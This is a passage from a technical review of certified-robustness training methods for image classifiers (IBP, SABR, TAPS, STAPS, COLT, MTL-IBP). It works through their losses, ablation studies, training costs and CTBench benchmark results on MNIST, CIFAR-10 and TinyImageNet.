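| Point B | 0.2 | −3.0 | 0.82 |
| Point C | −3.0 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Highest margins combined | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.24 |

A perfect attack on the cross-entropy returns A, where both margins are negative. It misses B and C, where the network is wrong. TAPS instead attacks each margin separately and combines the results:

$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\max_{\hat z \in [l, u]} m_i(\hat z)}\Big)$$

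In practice, the attack's result replaces each maximum. With perfect attacks, this loss is at least as high as the loss from a single attack, because each margin can reach its maximum at a different point. The loss also matches the verifier's task, which is to prove separately that each margin stays below zero. There may be no single input that produces all of these margins, but the same is true of the IBP loss.

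The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of attacks grows with the number of classes. Each attack runs only through the classifier, so it takes less time than an attack on the image.

### Multiplying by the IBP loss

A network that withstands latent attacks may still be too hard to verify. Mao and colleagues therefore add pressure towards tight intervals, by multiplying the two losses:

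$$L = L_{\text{TAPS}} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The product of the TAPS and IBP losses is close to zero if either loss is, provided the other is not too large. "Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training" interprets this as a logical "or", meaning that every training image should be certifiable with either the TAPS bounds or the IBP bounds. Images that IBP can handle then need no more attention, and training can use the closer TAPS estimate for the rest.

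The product rule gives a gradient with two terms, in which each loss scales the gradient of the other. Mao and colleagues add a weight $w$ to shift the balance:

$$\text{update direction} = \frac{2}{1 + w}\Big(w\, L_{\text{IBP}}\, \nabla L_{\text{TAPS}} + L_{\text{TAPS}}\, \nabla L_{\text{IBP}}\Big)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary gradient of the product. At $w = 0$ only the IBP gradient remains, and as $w$ grows the TAPS gradient increasingly dominates. With the default $w = 5$, the TAPS gradient on the example network, where the TAPS loss is 0.80 and the IBP loss 1.46, is multiplied by 2.44 and the IBP gradient by 0.27. Even at $w = 1$ the TAPS gradient would have the larger factor, since the TAPS loss never exceeds the IBP loss.

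In practice, Mao and colleagues average each loss over a batch of images before multiplying them. They proved that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and does not increase its variance, assuming a loss's value is independent of its gradient. Cross-entropy doesn't satisfy this assumption well, because an image with a loss near zero also has a gradient near zero.

The averaging also weakens the logical reading. Take an image whose only wrong class has a margin of −10 under latent attack and an IBP bound of 5. Its own product of losses would be about 0.0002, so training would almost ignore its loose bounds, much as Exp-IBP does. With batch averages, the average TAPS loss scales the IBP gradient of every image, including this one. The update then has the same form as in MTL-IBP, a weighted sum of the gradients of two average losses. The share of the IBP gradient is

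$$\frac{\bar L_{\text{TAPS}}}{\bar L_{\text{TAPS}} + w\, \bar L_{\text{IBP}}}$$

where the bars denote batch averages. For $w = 5$ this share is at most one sixth. If the averages were 0.80 and 1.46, it would be about a tenth. Unlike the fixed α of MTL-IBP, it adjusts itself during training and shrinks as the network gets better at withstanding latent attacks relative to its interval bounds.

The latent attacks also give a quick way to choose among trained networks. Mao and colleagues define TAPS accuracy as the share of images for which the network classifies all latent attack points correctly, and they use it to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, its correlation with certified accuracy was 0.997, but they seem to have pooled networks for 2/255 and 8/255, whose certified accuracies lie far apart, and this would raise the correlation.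 On average, TAPS accuracy exceeded certified accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about one point, and by 1.2 points on MNIST. TAPS accuracy is therefore close enough to reject poor settings without running a complete verifier on each network, but not to rank networks that differ by half a point.

### COLT, the method without a connector

The idea of attacking a network from inside a region of hidden values is older than TAPS. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). They describe training as a contest between a verifier, which encloses the hidden values in a convex region, and an adversary, which searches that region for points that make verification fail. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they reached 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and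 54.0% for the best other method at the time.

COLT encloses the hidden values in a zonotope instead of a box. A zonotope's coordinates can share sources of variation, so it can represent two hidden values rising together, which makes it tighter than a box but slower to compute. COLT also has no gradient connector, so no gradient reaches the layers before the cut, and Balunovic and Vechev have to train in stages. In the first stage, the whole network is the classifier and the attack changes the image. They then freeze the first layer, compute a zonotope for its outputs, and train the remaining layers against attacks inside it. Later stages repeat this with the cut deeper in the network.

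De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out the loss for each stage. To the attack loss it adds a penalty on the next layer's ReLUs,

$$\rho_j \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(-l_k)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k)$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ now bound the input of ReLU $k$. The penalty is zero for a stable ReLU. For an unstable one with an input between −1 and 2, it is $2\rho_j$. At the start of each stage, the loss shifts gradually from that of the previous stage to the new one. Balunovic and Vechev used a different penalty weight $\rho_j$ and a different training radius at every stage, and De Palma and colleagues consider the method hard to deploy for this reason. Their own IBP-R, which applies a similar penalty to all layers at once using interval bounds, trained in less than a third of the time at 2/255.

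According to Mao and colleagues, COLT never trains the feature extractor for precise bounds because it lacks joint training, so only the classifier adapts to the imprecision. This is somewhat too strong, since the penalty does discourage unstable ReLUs in a layer before that layer is frozen. But later training can't correct a frozen layer, even if its bounds cause problems further on. TAPS can keep adjusting the early layers until the end of training.

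Mao and colleagues report that COLT needs almost two days to train a four-layer network. Certifying the trained network is also slow, because fast bounds are ineffective on COLT-trained networks and certification requires mixed-integer programming. The COLT code released by ETH Zurich (2020) uses the commercial solver Gurobi and can take several days to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### STAPS

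TAPS still passes the whole ball through the feature extractor, so the early layers get the same large boxes as in IBP. STAPS passes SABR's small box through the feature extractor instead. The latent attacks then search the resulting hidden box, using the same connector and one attack for each wrong class. In the product, the SABR loss replaces the IBP loss, so after the initial ε schedule, training no longer needs intervals for the whole ball.

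Mao and colleagues justify combining SABR and TAPS by pointing to how boxes grow. A box expands from layer to layer whatever its initial size, so SABR has to compromise between relaxing the early layers too much and the later ones too little. TAPS relaxes only the later layers, by stopping the intervals before they reach them. When the methods are combined, λ controls the early layers and the cut controls the later ones, which should spread the relaxation more evenly. Theory and measurement both support the claim that boxes grow, but the argument does not establish how much pressure each layer should have.

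On the example network with λ = 0.5, suppose the attack on the image finds the worst input, (1, −1). The small box is then [0, 1] by [−1, 0], as before, and the hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The latent attack moves to the corner (1, 2), which no input produces, and the margin there is 0.5 + 2 − 2.8 = −0.3.

| Method | Where the intervals start | Where they stop | Margin | Loss |
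|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | whole ball | output | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | small box | output | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| TAPS | whole ball | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| STAPS, λ = 0.5 | small box | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | −0.3 | 0.55 |
| True worst case | – | – | −0.8 | 0.37 |

SABR and TAPS agree here only because of the choice of λ. SABR reduces the errors on both sides of the cut by using a smaller region, while TAPS removes the error after the cut. STAPS is the only method in the table that gives a negative margin, and the true margin is also negative. For any λ, the STAPS margin is λ − 0.8 and the SABR margin is 2λ − 0.8, so STAPS halves the overestimate that SABR leaves.

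STAPS's lower estimate is a disadvantage when the attack on the image fails. If that attack ends at (1, 1) instead, the SABR margin is 4λ − 1.8 and the STAPS margin is 2λ − 1.8. SABR's estimate then falls below the true maximum when λ is less than 0.25, and STAPS's when λ is less than 0.5. At λ = 0.1, STAPS returns a margin of −1.6 and a loss of only 0.18, so the input would have little effect on training even though its worst-case loss is 0.37. The latent attack in STAPS can also fail, because it may miss the highest margin in its box. With ordinary interval rules, SABR's loss is never below the loss at the attacked image, but TAPS and STAPS lack this guarantee when their latent attacks stop early.

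Mao and colleagues chose these settings:

| Dataset and ε | TAPS, ReLU layers in classifier | STAPS, ReLU layers in classifier | STAPS, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |

Except on TinyImageNet, the values of λ are those that Müller and colleagues used for SABR. For the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, TAPS needs a much larger classifier than STAPS. This fits the explanation above, because moving the cut forward is the main way for TAPS to relax the early layers, whereas STAPS can use λ.

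### The cost of a training step

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues express the time for a training step in terms of $T$, the time ordinary training takes per batch. The formulas also use $M$, the total number of attack steps including restarts; $K$, the number of classes; and $t$, the part of $T$ spent in the feature extractor. The last three columns evaluate the formulas at $M = 8$, in units of $T$.

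| Method | Cost per batch | 10 classes, classifier 10% of $T$ | 10 classes, classifier 50% of $T$ | 200 classes, classifier 10% of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $2T$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SABR | $(M+2)T$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TAPS | $2t + K(M+1)(T-t)$ | 10.8 | 46 | 181.8 |
| STAPS | TAPS cost $+\,(M+1)T$ | 19.8 | 55 | 190.8 |

IBP needs two passes, one for each end of the intervals. SABR adds an attack on the image. TAPS replaces that attack with one per class, each running only through the classifier. With ten classes, a TAPS step takes about as long as a SABR step if the classifier accounts for a tenth of the computation, and several times as long if it accounts for half. STAPS always takes longer than TAPS when the network is split at the same point, because it also needs the attack on the image. The TAPS formula seems to omit the interval pass through the classifier that the product loss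 requires, but including it would add little computation.

The formulas predict the order of the measured training times better than they predict the ratios between them. The times below are from CTBench, in hours on a single GPU. Some rows were measured on different hardware, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 11 | 6.9 |
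| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 31 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.1 | 11 | 9.2 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19 | 31 | 78 | 92 |

STAPS trained faster than TAPS only in the two settings where TAPS has a larger classifier than STAPS, with three ReLU layers on MNIST at 0.1 and five on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the other three settings, both classifiers have one ReLU layer in CTBench, and STAPS took longer. TAPS was faster even than SABR on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where its attacks cover only the end of the network. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TAPS took two and a half times as long as SABR despite its one-ReLU-layer classifier.

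The measured ratios are smaller than those calculated from the formulas. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack has eight steps and three starting points, so $M$ is 24 and a SABR step should take 13 times as long as an IBP step. The whole SABR run took only twice as long as the IBP run. One likely reason is that a graphics processor can run several attacks in parallel, while the formulas count them as if they ran one after another.

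Larger classifiers can still make TAPS impractical when there are many classes. In their original TinyImageNet experiments, Mao and colleagues needed three and a half days to train a TAPS network with one ReLU layer in the classifier, and almost eleven days with two.

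## Experiments that change one part of a method

SABR, TAPS and STAPS each change several things about IBP training at once, so a higher final accuracy does not show which change produced it. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they alter or remove one part of a method, retrain the network and compare the results. An ablation can show that a part makes a difference while all other settings stay fixed, but the part might not matter if those settings were tuned again for each variant. Even minor settings can have large effects. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues varied only the weight of the L1 penalty, which discourages large network weights, in IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%.

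The ablations of SABR date from 2022 and those of TAPS and STAPS from 2023. In both cases the researchers tested their own methods on small images and usually trained one network per variant. Mao and colleagues repeated the training three times for the best method on each MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmark. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.46 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two single runs may be chance.

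### How close each loss comes to the worst case

To check how precise the TAPS loss is, Mao and colleagues used MNIST and CNN3, a network small enough for a mixed-integer solver to find the exact worst case. For each test image they computed

$$\text{error} = \hat m - \max_{i \ne y}\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m_i(x')$$

where $\hat m$ is a method's estimate of the largest margin. A positive error is an overestimate.

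Mao and colleagues report that the mean error was about six times smaller with SABR than with IBP, and another five times smaller with TAPS. Large positive and negative errors can cancel out in a mean, but TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance. In the detailed comparison, they applied all the estimates to a single network trained with TAPS, which might have favoured TAPS, but the pattern was the same on networks trained with other methods. SABR's error depends on λ, which was 0.4 here, so the ratios would change with another value.

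On CNN3, precision, natural accuracy and certified accuracy all increased from IBP to SABR to TAPS. Mao and colleagues conclude that the more precise loss produces the better network. But this is weak evidence that precision caused the improvement, because the comparison covers only three methods and they differ in more than precision.

De Palma and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They trained CNN7 on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, trying five values of α or λ at each radius, and evaluated the networks on the other 20%. To approximate the exact worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound on 100 images, for 15 seconds per margin, and calculated a loss from the resulting bounds. They considered the best network to be the one with the smallest sum of natural loss and branch-and-bound loss.

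The closest estimate did not always give the best network. At 2/255, networks were better when the training loss was above the branch-and-bound loss, and at 8/255 when it was below it. The 2/255 result is stronger evidence because the branch-and-bound loss is itself an upper bound, so a training loss above it overestimates the true worst-case loss by at least the difference between the two. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could still be close to the true value.

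These findings are compatible with the CNN3 measurements. IBP's estimate is far too high, and reducing it seems to help. Once the estimate is roughly right, making it more accurate does not reliably improve the network.

### The size and position of SABR's box

Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and evaluated them on the first 1,000 test images. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose as λ fell. The effect on certified accuracy depended on the verifier. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, interval bounds, DeepPoly (an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds) and MN-BaB gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As λ fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly with interval bounds, although training still used intervals, and more slowly with DeepPoly. Only MN-BaB's certified accuracy rose at first, and it then fell at the smallest values of λ.

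Judged by interval bounds alone, shrinking the box would have appeared to make results worse. The pattern was the same at perturbation radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and stronger in a network with half as many filters per layer, which IBP over-regularises more easily.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues later plotted similar curves at 2/255 for λ in SABR and STAPS and for α in MTL-IBP. Lowering the parameter from a high value first raised both natural and certified accuracy. Past an optimum, natural accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell steeply. Some methods are more sensitive to the parameter than others. De Palma and colleagues found Exp-IBP worked well at 2/255 only in a narrow range around α = 0.1.

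Müller and colleagues also examined why smaller boxes allow higher accuracy. They trained one network with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.05, and compared the gradient of each network's training loss with the gradient of its ordinary loss on unperturbed images. The mean cosine similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, so a SABR update does more to improve natural accuracy. For the loss on attacked images, the similarities were 0.80 and 0.91. SABR's higher similarity there is partly due to its construction, since a small box around an attacked point has a loss close to the loss at that point. The measurement also compares two different networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

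In another experiment at 2/255, Müller and colleagues kept λ at 0.05 and changed either the position of the box or how they bounded it. The results are again for the first 1,000 test images.

| Variant | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the unperturbed image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Box at a random position in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
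| Box may extend beyond the ball | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

SABR loses more than half of its certified accuracy if it places its small box without an attack, because training also has to cover the part of the ball where the loss is high. The drop in accuracy would have been hard to predict from measurements on trained networks. When Müller and colleagues computed interval losses for networks trained with IBP and SABR, boxes around attacked points had only slightly higher losses than boxes of the same size around unperturbed images. The box's position probably matters more during training, before the network has learnt to withstand attacks.

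The attack can be fairly weak, since using a single step lowers accuracy by only 2.8 points. Letting the box extend beyond the ball raises accuracy by 0.9 points, but that is only nine images out of 1,000.

The last variant used CROWN-IBP bounds instead of interval bounds for the small box. Although CROWN-IBP bounds are generally tighter, this lowered certified accuracy by 4.3 points and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. The paradox that Jovanović and colleagues described for whole balls therefore seems to hold for small boxes too.

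These experiments used ordinary interval rules, so they do not measure how much ReLU shrinking contributes.

### How much TAPS depends on the IBP loss

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues varied the gradient weight $w$, which shifts the balance in TAPS from the IBP loss towards the latent-attack loss. The last column gives the mean verification time.

| Training loss | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Seconds |
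|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 |
| Product, $w = 0$ | 97.37% | 93.32% | 93.06% | 2.7 |
| Product, $w = 1$ | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 |
| Product, $w = 5$ | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 |
| Product, $w = 10$ | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 |
| Product, $w = 15$ * | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 |
| Product, $w = 20$ * | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 |
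| Product, TAPS gradient only * | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% | 569.7 |
| TAPS loss alone * | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 |

For the rows with an asterisk, Mao and colleagues stopped the evaluation after two days, having covered only part of the test set. At 817 seconds per image, two days is enough for about 210 images. The percentages in these rows are therefore rough, and differences of a point or so from the other rows mean little. But the fall from 93.62% to 17.50% is much too large to come from the choice of images.

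Adversarial accuracy stays near 94% throughout, so the networks with low certified accuracy resist attacks about as well as the others, but they are harder to verify. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is 0.22 points with the IBP loss alone, 1.41 points at $w = 10$, and 77 points with the TAPS loss alone. A faster verifier or a longer time limit could move the best weight above 5, because the verifier would then certify more of the images on which the network already seems robust.

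The last row is also strong evidence that precision alone does not explain TAPS's results. On CNN3, the TAPS loss was the closest estimate of the worst case, but a network trained on it alone is nearly impossible to certify. Training needs the IBP loss to keep the interval bounds tight, even though it estimates the worst case much less accurately.

The improvement over IBP in this table is 0.47 points, which is probably real because the three repeated TAPS runs averaged 93.57% with a standard deviation of 0.02. But Mao and colleagues gained more in CTBench by tuning IBP, which raised its certified accuracy from 93.18% with settings from the literature to 93.80%, higher than any in the table. The ablation therefore shows that latent attacks helped under the settings of 2023, when IBP had not reached its best result.

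The weight mattered less on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rose from 19.72% with the IBP loss alone to 20.89% at $w = 10$, then fell to 20.44% at $w = 20$. The mean verification time stayed below six seconds, so a weight of 20 does not always cause the steep rise in verification time seen on MNIST.

### Where to cut the network

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with every possible number of ReLU layers in the classifier, from none (IBP training) to all six. They certified each network with MN-BaB and also with interval bounds alone.

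| ReLU layers in classifier | Natural, 2/255 | MN-BaB, 2/255 | Intervals, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | MN-BaB, 8/255 | Intervals, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% | 34.26% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 32.92% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% | 28.94% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% | 29.14% |
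| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% | 29.14% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% | 28.83% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% | 29.97% |

At ε = 2/255, a larger classifier raised natural accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and certified accuracy by up to 5, far more than the spread between repeated runs. It also widened the gap between the accuracy certified by MN-BaB and by interval bounds from 2.6 points to 37. The gap was even larger for an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1 with four ReLU layers in the classifier, where MN-BaB certified 98.03% of the test images and interval bounds certified 4.75%.

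With all six ReLU layers in the classifier, TAPS is close to an ordinary attack on the image combined with the IBP loss. This version reached 61.11% at 2/255, 0.45 points less than the best split. Most of the gain over IBP at this radius therefore seems to come from combining an attack with the IBP loss, and little from attacking inside the network. This fits De Palma and colleagues' argument that simple mixtures are enough.

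At 8/255, certified accuracy peaked with one ReLU layer in the classifier, dropped by two points with a second and stayed below its peak with more. Mao and colleagues suspect that larger classifiers make training too difficult and that the IBP loss then starts to dominate. They tested this by measuring TAPS accuracy, the share of images that withstand all latent attacks, at cuts other than the one used in training. At each cut, the network trained with that cut should score highest, as it did at 2/255 and on MNIST. At 8/255, the network trained with one ReLU layer in the classifier scored highest at every cut, so the others had evidently failed to minimise their own training loss well.

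Even the peak at 8/255 may be chance. It exceeds the IBP result by 0.5 points, but the three repeated runs with this setting averaged 34.57% (standard deviation 0.46), which is no better than the single IBP run. According to the CTBench paper, results in this literature are often the best of three random seeds, which would explain why a published figure is higher than the average of its repeats.

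### The connector and the latent attacks

Mao and colleagues varied the constant $c$ of the gradient connector and found, as they expected, that the binary connector ($c = 0$) gave poor TAPS and natural accuracy. They did not report certified accuracy for this experiment, so the evidence for their choice of $c = 0.5$ rests on TAPS accuracy, which peaked there.

TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class. "Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training" tests this choice on MNIST at ε = 0.3 by replacing the separate attacks with a single attack on the cross-entropy. Separate attacks raised certified accuracy from 92.91% to 93.03% with three ReLU layers in the classifier, and from 92.41% to 92.70% with six. These are small gains for roughly nine times as many attacks. With one ReLU layer, training with a single attack collapsed in every run and ended with a natural accuracy of 31.47%,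 compared with 97.94% for separate attacks. The separate attacks therefore seem to matter mainly because they keep training stable, at least for the small classifiers that TAPS uses in most settings.

The strength of the latent attack made little difference on the same benchmark:

| Attack steps | Certified, 1 restart | Certified, 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.36% | 93.47% |
| 5 | 93.15% | 93.55% |
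| 20 | 93.62% | 93.52% |
| 100 | 93.46% | 93.55% |

Mao and colleagues interpret these results as showing that stronger attacks slightly increase certified accuracy and slightly reduce natural accuracy. Natural accuracy was highest with a single step, at 98.22%, and close to 98% otherwise. The increase in certified accuracy is less clear. With three restarts, all four values lie within 0.08 points of each other, and with one restart they go up and down. The highest of the eight values, 93.62%, is also the main result Mao and colleagues report, and the lowest equals their IBP result. A single step may therefore be enough, which would make TAPS much faster to train.

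### Whether SABR and TAPS complement each other

To support their case for STAPS, which propagates small boxes through the early layers and uses latent attacks for the later ones, Mao and colleagues measured how loose interval bounds are in the classifier. They bounded the margin from the same hidden box, once with intervals and once with a latent attack, and took the difference. This is the difference between the IBP and TAPS bounds when the hidden box comes from the whole ball, and between the SABR and STAPS bounds when it comes from the small box.

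A large difference means that training has done little to tighten the intervals in the later layers. The differences were much smaller in networks trained with SABR than in those trained with TAPS, and largest in those trained with STAPS. SABR therefore still constrains the later layers strongly, and adding latent attacks weakens that constraint. The distributions of the two kinds of difference also had similar shapes, though different scales, so intervals seem to be loose in the later layers even when they start from a small box.

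This comparison supports the account of where each method reduces the pressure, but testing whether reducing it in both places gives a better network requires comparing accuracies. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with one ReLU layer in the classifier, TAPS certified 57.48% of the test images and STAPS 62.98%, so the small box adds a lot to TAPS. However, Mao and colleagues also used $w = 5$ for TAPS and $w = 2$ for STAPS, so the small box may not account for the whole gain.

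The latent attack adds much less to SABR, which already reached 62.84% at this radius. At 8/255, STAPS reached 34.65%, slightly worse than SABR's 35.13%. STAPS clearly improved on both of its components only on TinyImageNet. With one ReLU layer in the classifier, it certified 22.04% of the images there, compared with 20.82% for TAPS and 20.46% for SABR.

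## Benchmark results with one tuned setting per method

A fair comparison of whole methods has to tune each one separately. Researchers usually report the results as one network per method and benchmark, and the papers on SABR, TAPS and STAPS showed steady progress over IBP this way. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues retrained the methods in one codebase and certified them with one verifier. The newer methods kept most of their lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, but lost their small leads in certified accuracy at larger radii.

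### The published figures

Müller and colleagues claimed that SABR outperformed all existing certified training methods on all common benchmarks, in both natural and certified accuracy. A year later, Mao and colleagues claimed the best results in many settings for TAPS and STAPS. The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The IBP figures come from Shi and colleagues and the MTL-IBP figures from De Palma and colleagues.

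| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.19 / 98.39 | 99.15 / 98.37 | 99.25 / 98.38 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 98.53 / 93.51 | 98.80 / 93.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 79.76 / 62.98 | 80.11 / 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
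| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 28.34 / 20.82 | 28.98 / 22.16 | 37.56 / 26.09 |

SABR beats IBP in every row, but its lead in certified accuracy ranges from ten points at 2/255 to 0.16 points at 8/255. The TAPS paper describes STAPS's result on TinyImageNet as an improvement of almost 10%, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain over SABR is 1.7 percentage points.

These comparisons put IBP at a disadvantage. Both papers certified their own networks with MN-BaB but copied the other results from earlier work, including IBP results that Shi and colleagues had certified with interval bounds. In the TAPS paper's ablation, an IBP network certified with MN-BaB reached 56.14% at 2/255, compared with 52.85% in the main table. Using the higher figure would reduce STAPS's lead over IBP from 10.1 points to 6.8.

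### How CTBench reran the methods

CTBench trains every method on CNN7 with the same starting weights, warm-up penalties and number of epochs per benchmark. Each method's robust loss, such as the SABR or TAPS loss, enters the same formula:

$$L = \kappa\, L(x, y) + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{robust}} + L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The weight κ has the same role as in the original IBP recipe, but here it stays constant and any method can use it. Earlier code for the newer methods effectively fixed it at zero because of the mismatched batch-normalisation statistics that CTBench corrects. Mao and colleagues report that setting κ above zero can greatly improve both accuracies at small radii. The setting chosen for SABR at 2/255 has κ = 0.3.

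CTBench corrects a second error in batch normalisation. If a batch is too large for the processor's memory, a program can split it into parts and add up their gradients before updating the weights. Some implementations normalised each part with its own mean and variance, so the split changed the result. CTBench first computes these statistics over the whole batch, which takes only a little more time.

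The search for settings relied partly on judgement and did not try every combination. It covered:

- six weights for the L1 penalty, plus a seventh at 2/255 on CIFAR-10
- κ of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3
- training radii of 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times the test radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and one fixed choice elsewhere
- six values of the gradient weight $w$ for TAPS and STAPS
- three values of α for MTL-IBP on each benchmark
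- for SABR and STAPS, mostly the published λ, which Mao and colleagues raised in steps of 0.1 if many images survived attack without a certificate

For certification, CTBench tries interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP, and runs MN-BaB only on the images that remain. The limit is 1,000 seconds per image.

Each figure in CTBench's main table comes from one run with the same random seed. This is stricter than reporting the best of three runs, as earlier papers often did. But CTBench, like those papers, chooses settings using the same images on which it reports accuracy. Some settings will therefore have won because they happened to suit these images, and the figures are probably slightly too high. Methods with more settings to try, such as STAPS, can gain more from this than IBP. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 64%, the standard error from the choice of images is about half a percentage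 point, so the bias is unlikely to explain gaps of several points.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better code rather than better settings. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning, since the published settings gave almost the same result in CTBench as in the literature. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer network with CTBench's settings, using both their own code and De Palma and colleagues' code. Certified accuracy was higher with CTBench's code, by 1.0 point for MTL-IBP, 1.8 for SABR and 11.1 for IBP. This comparison favours CTBench, because the settings had been tuned with its code.

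### What remained of the lead over IBP

CTBench's main results, again with natural accuracy first, are:

| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.11 / 98.47 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
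| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Certified accuracy is higher than previously published results in 22 of the 25 cases. IBP gained more than any of the newer methods on four of the five benchmarks, so their leads over IBP shrank. SABR's lead at 2/255 fell from 10.0 to 7.6 points. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS's lead fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points, and SABR and STAPS dropped below IBP.

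Natural accuracy rose in only 12 of the 25 cases. At radius 2/255, it fell for all four newer methods, by 2.7 points for STAPS, so part of their higher certified accuracy there may come from settings that give up some natural accuracy rather than from better training.

Mao and colleagues also trained every method with three random seeds. The next table gives the mean certified accuracy and its standard deviation.

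| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 98.31 ± 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 93.82 ± 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 64.00 ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |
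| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.87 ± 0.19 | 21.14 ± 0.20 | 21.54 ± 0.22 | 22.03 ± 0.25 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

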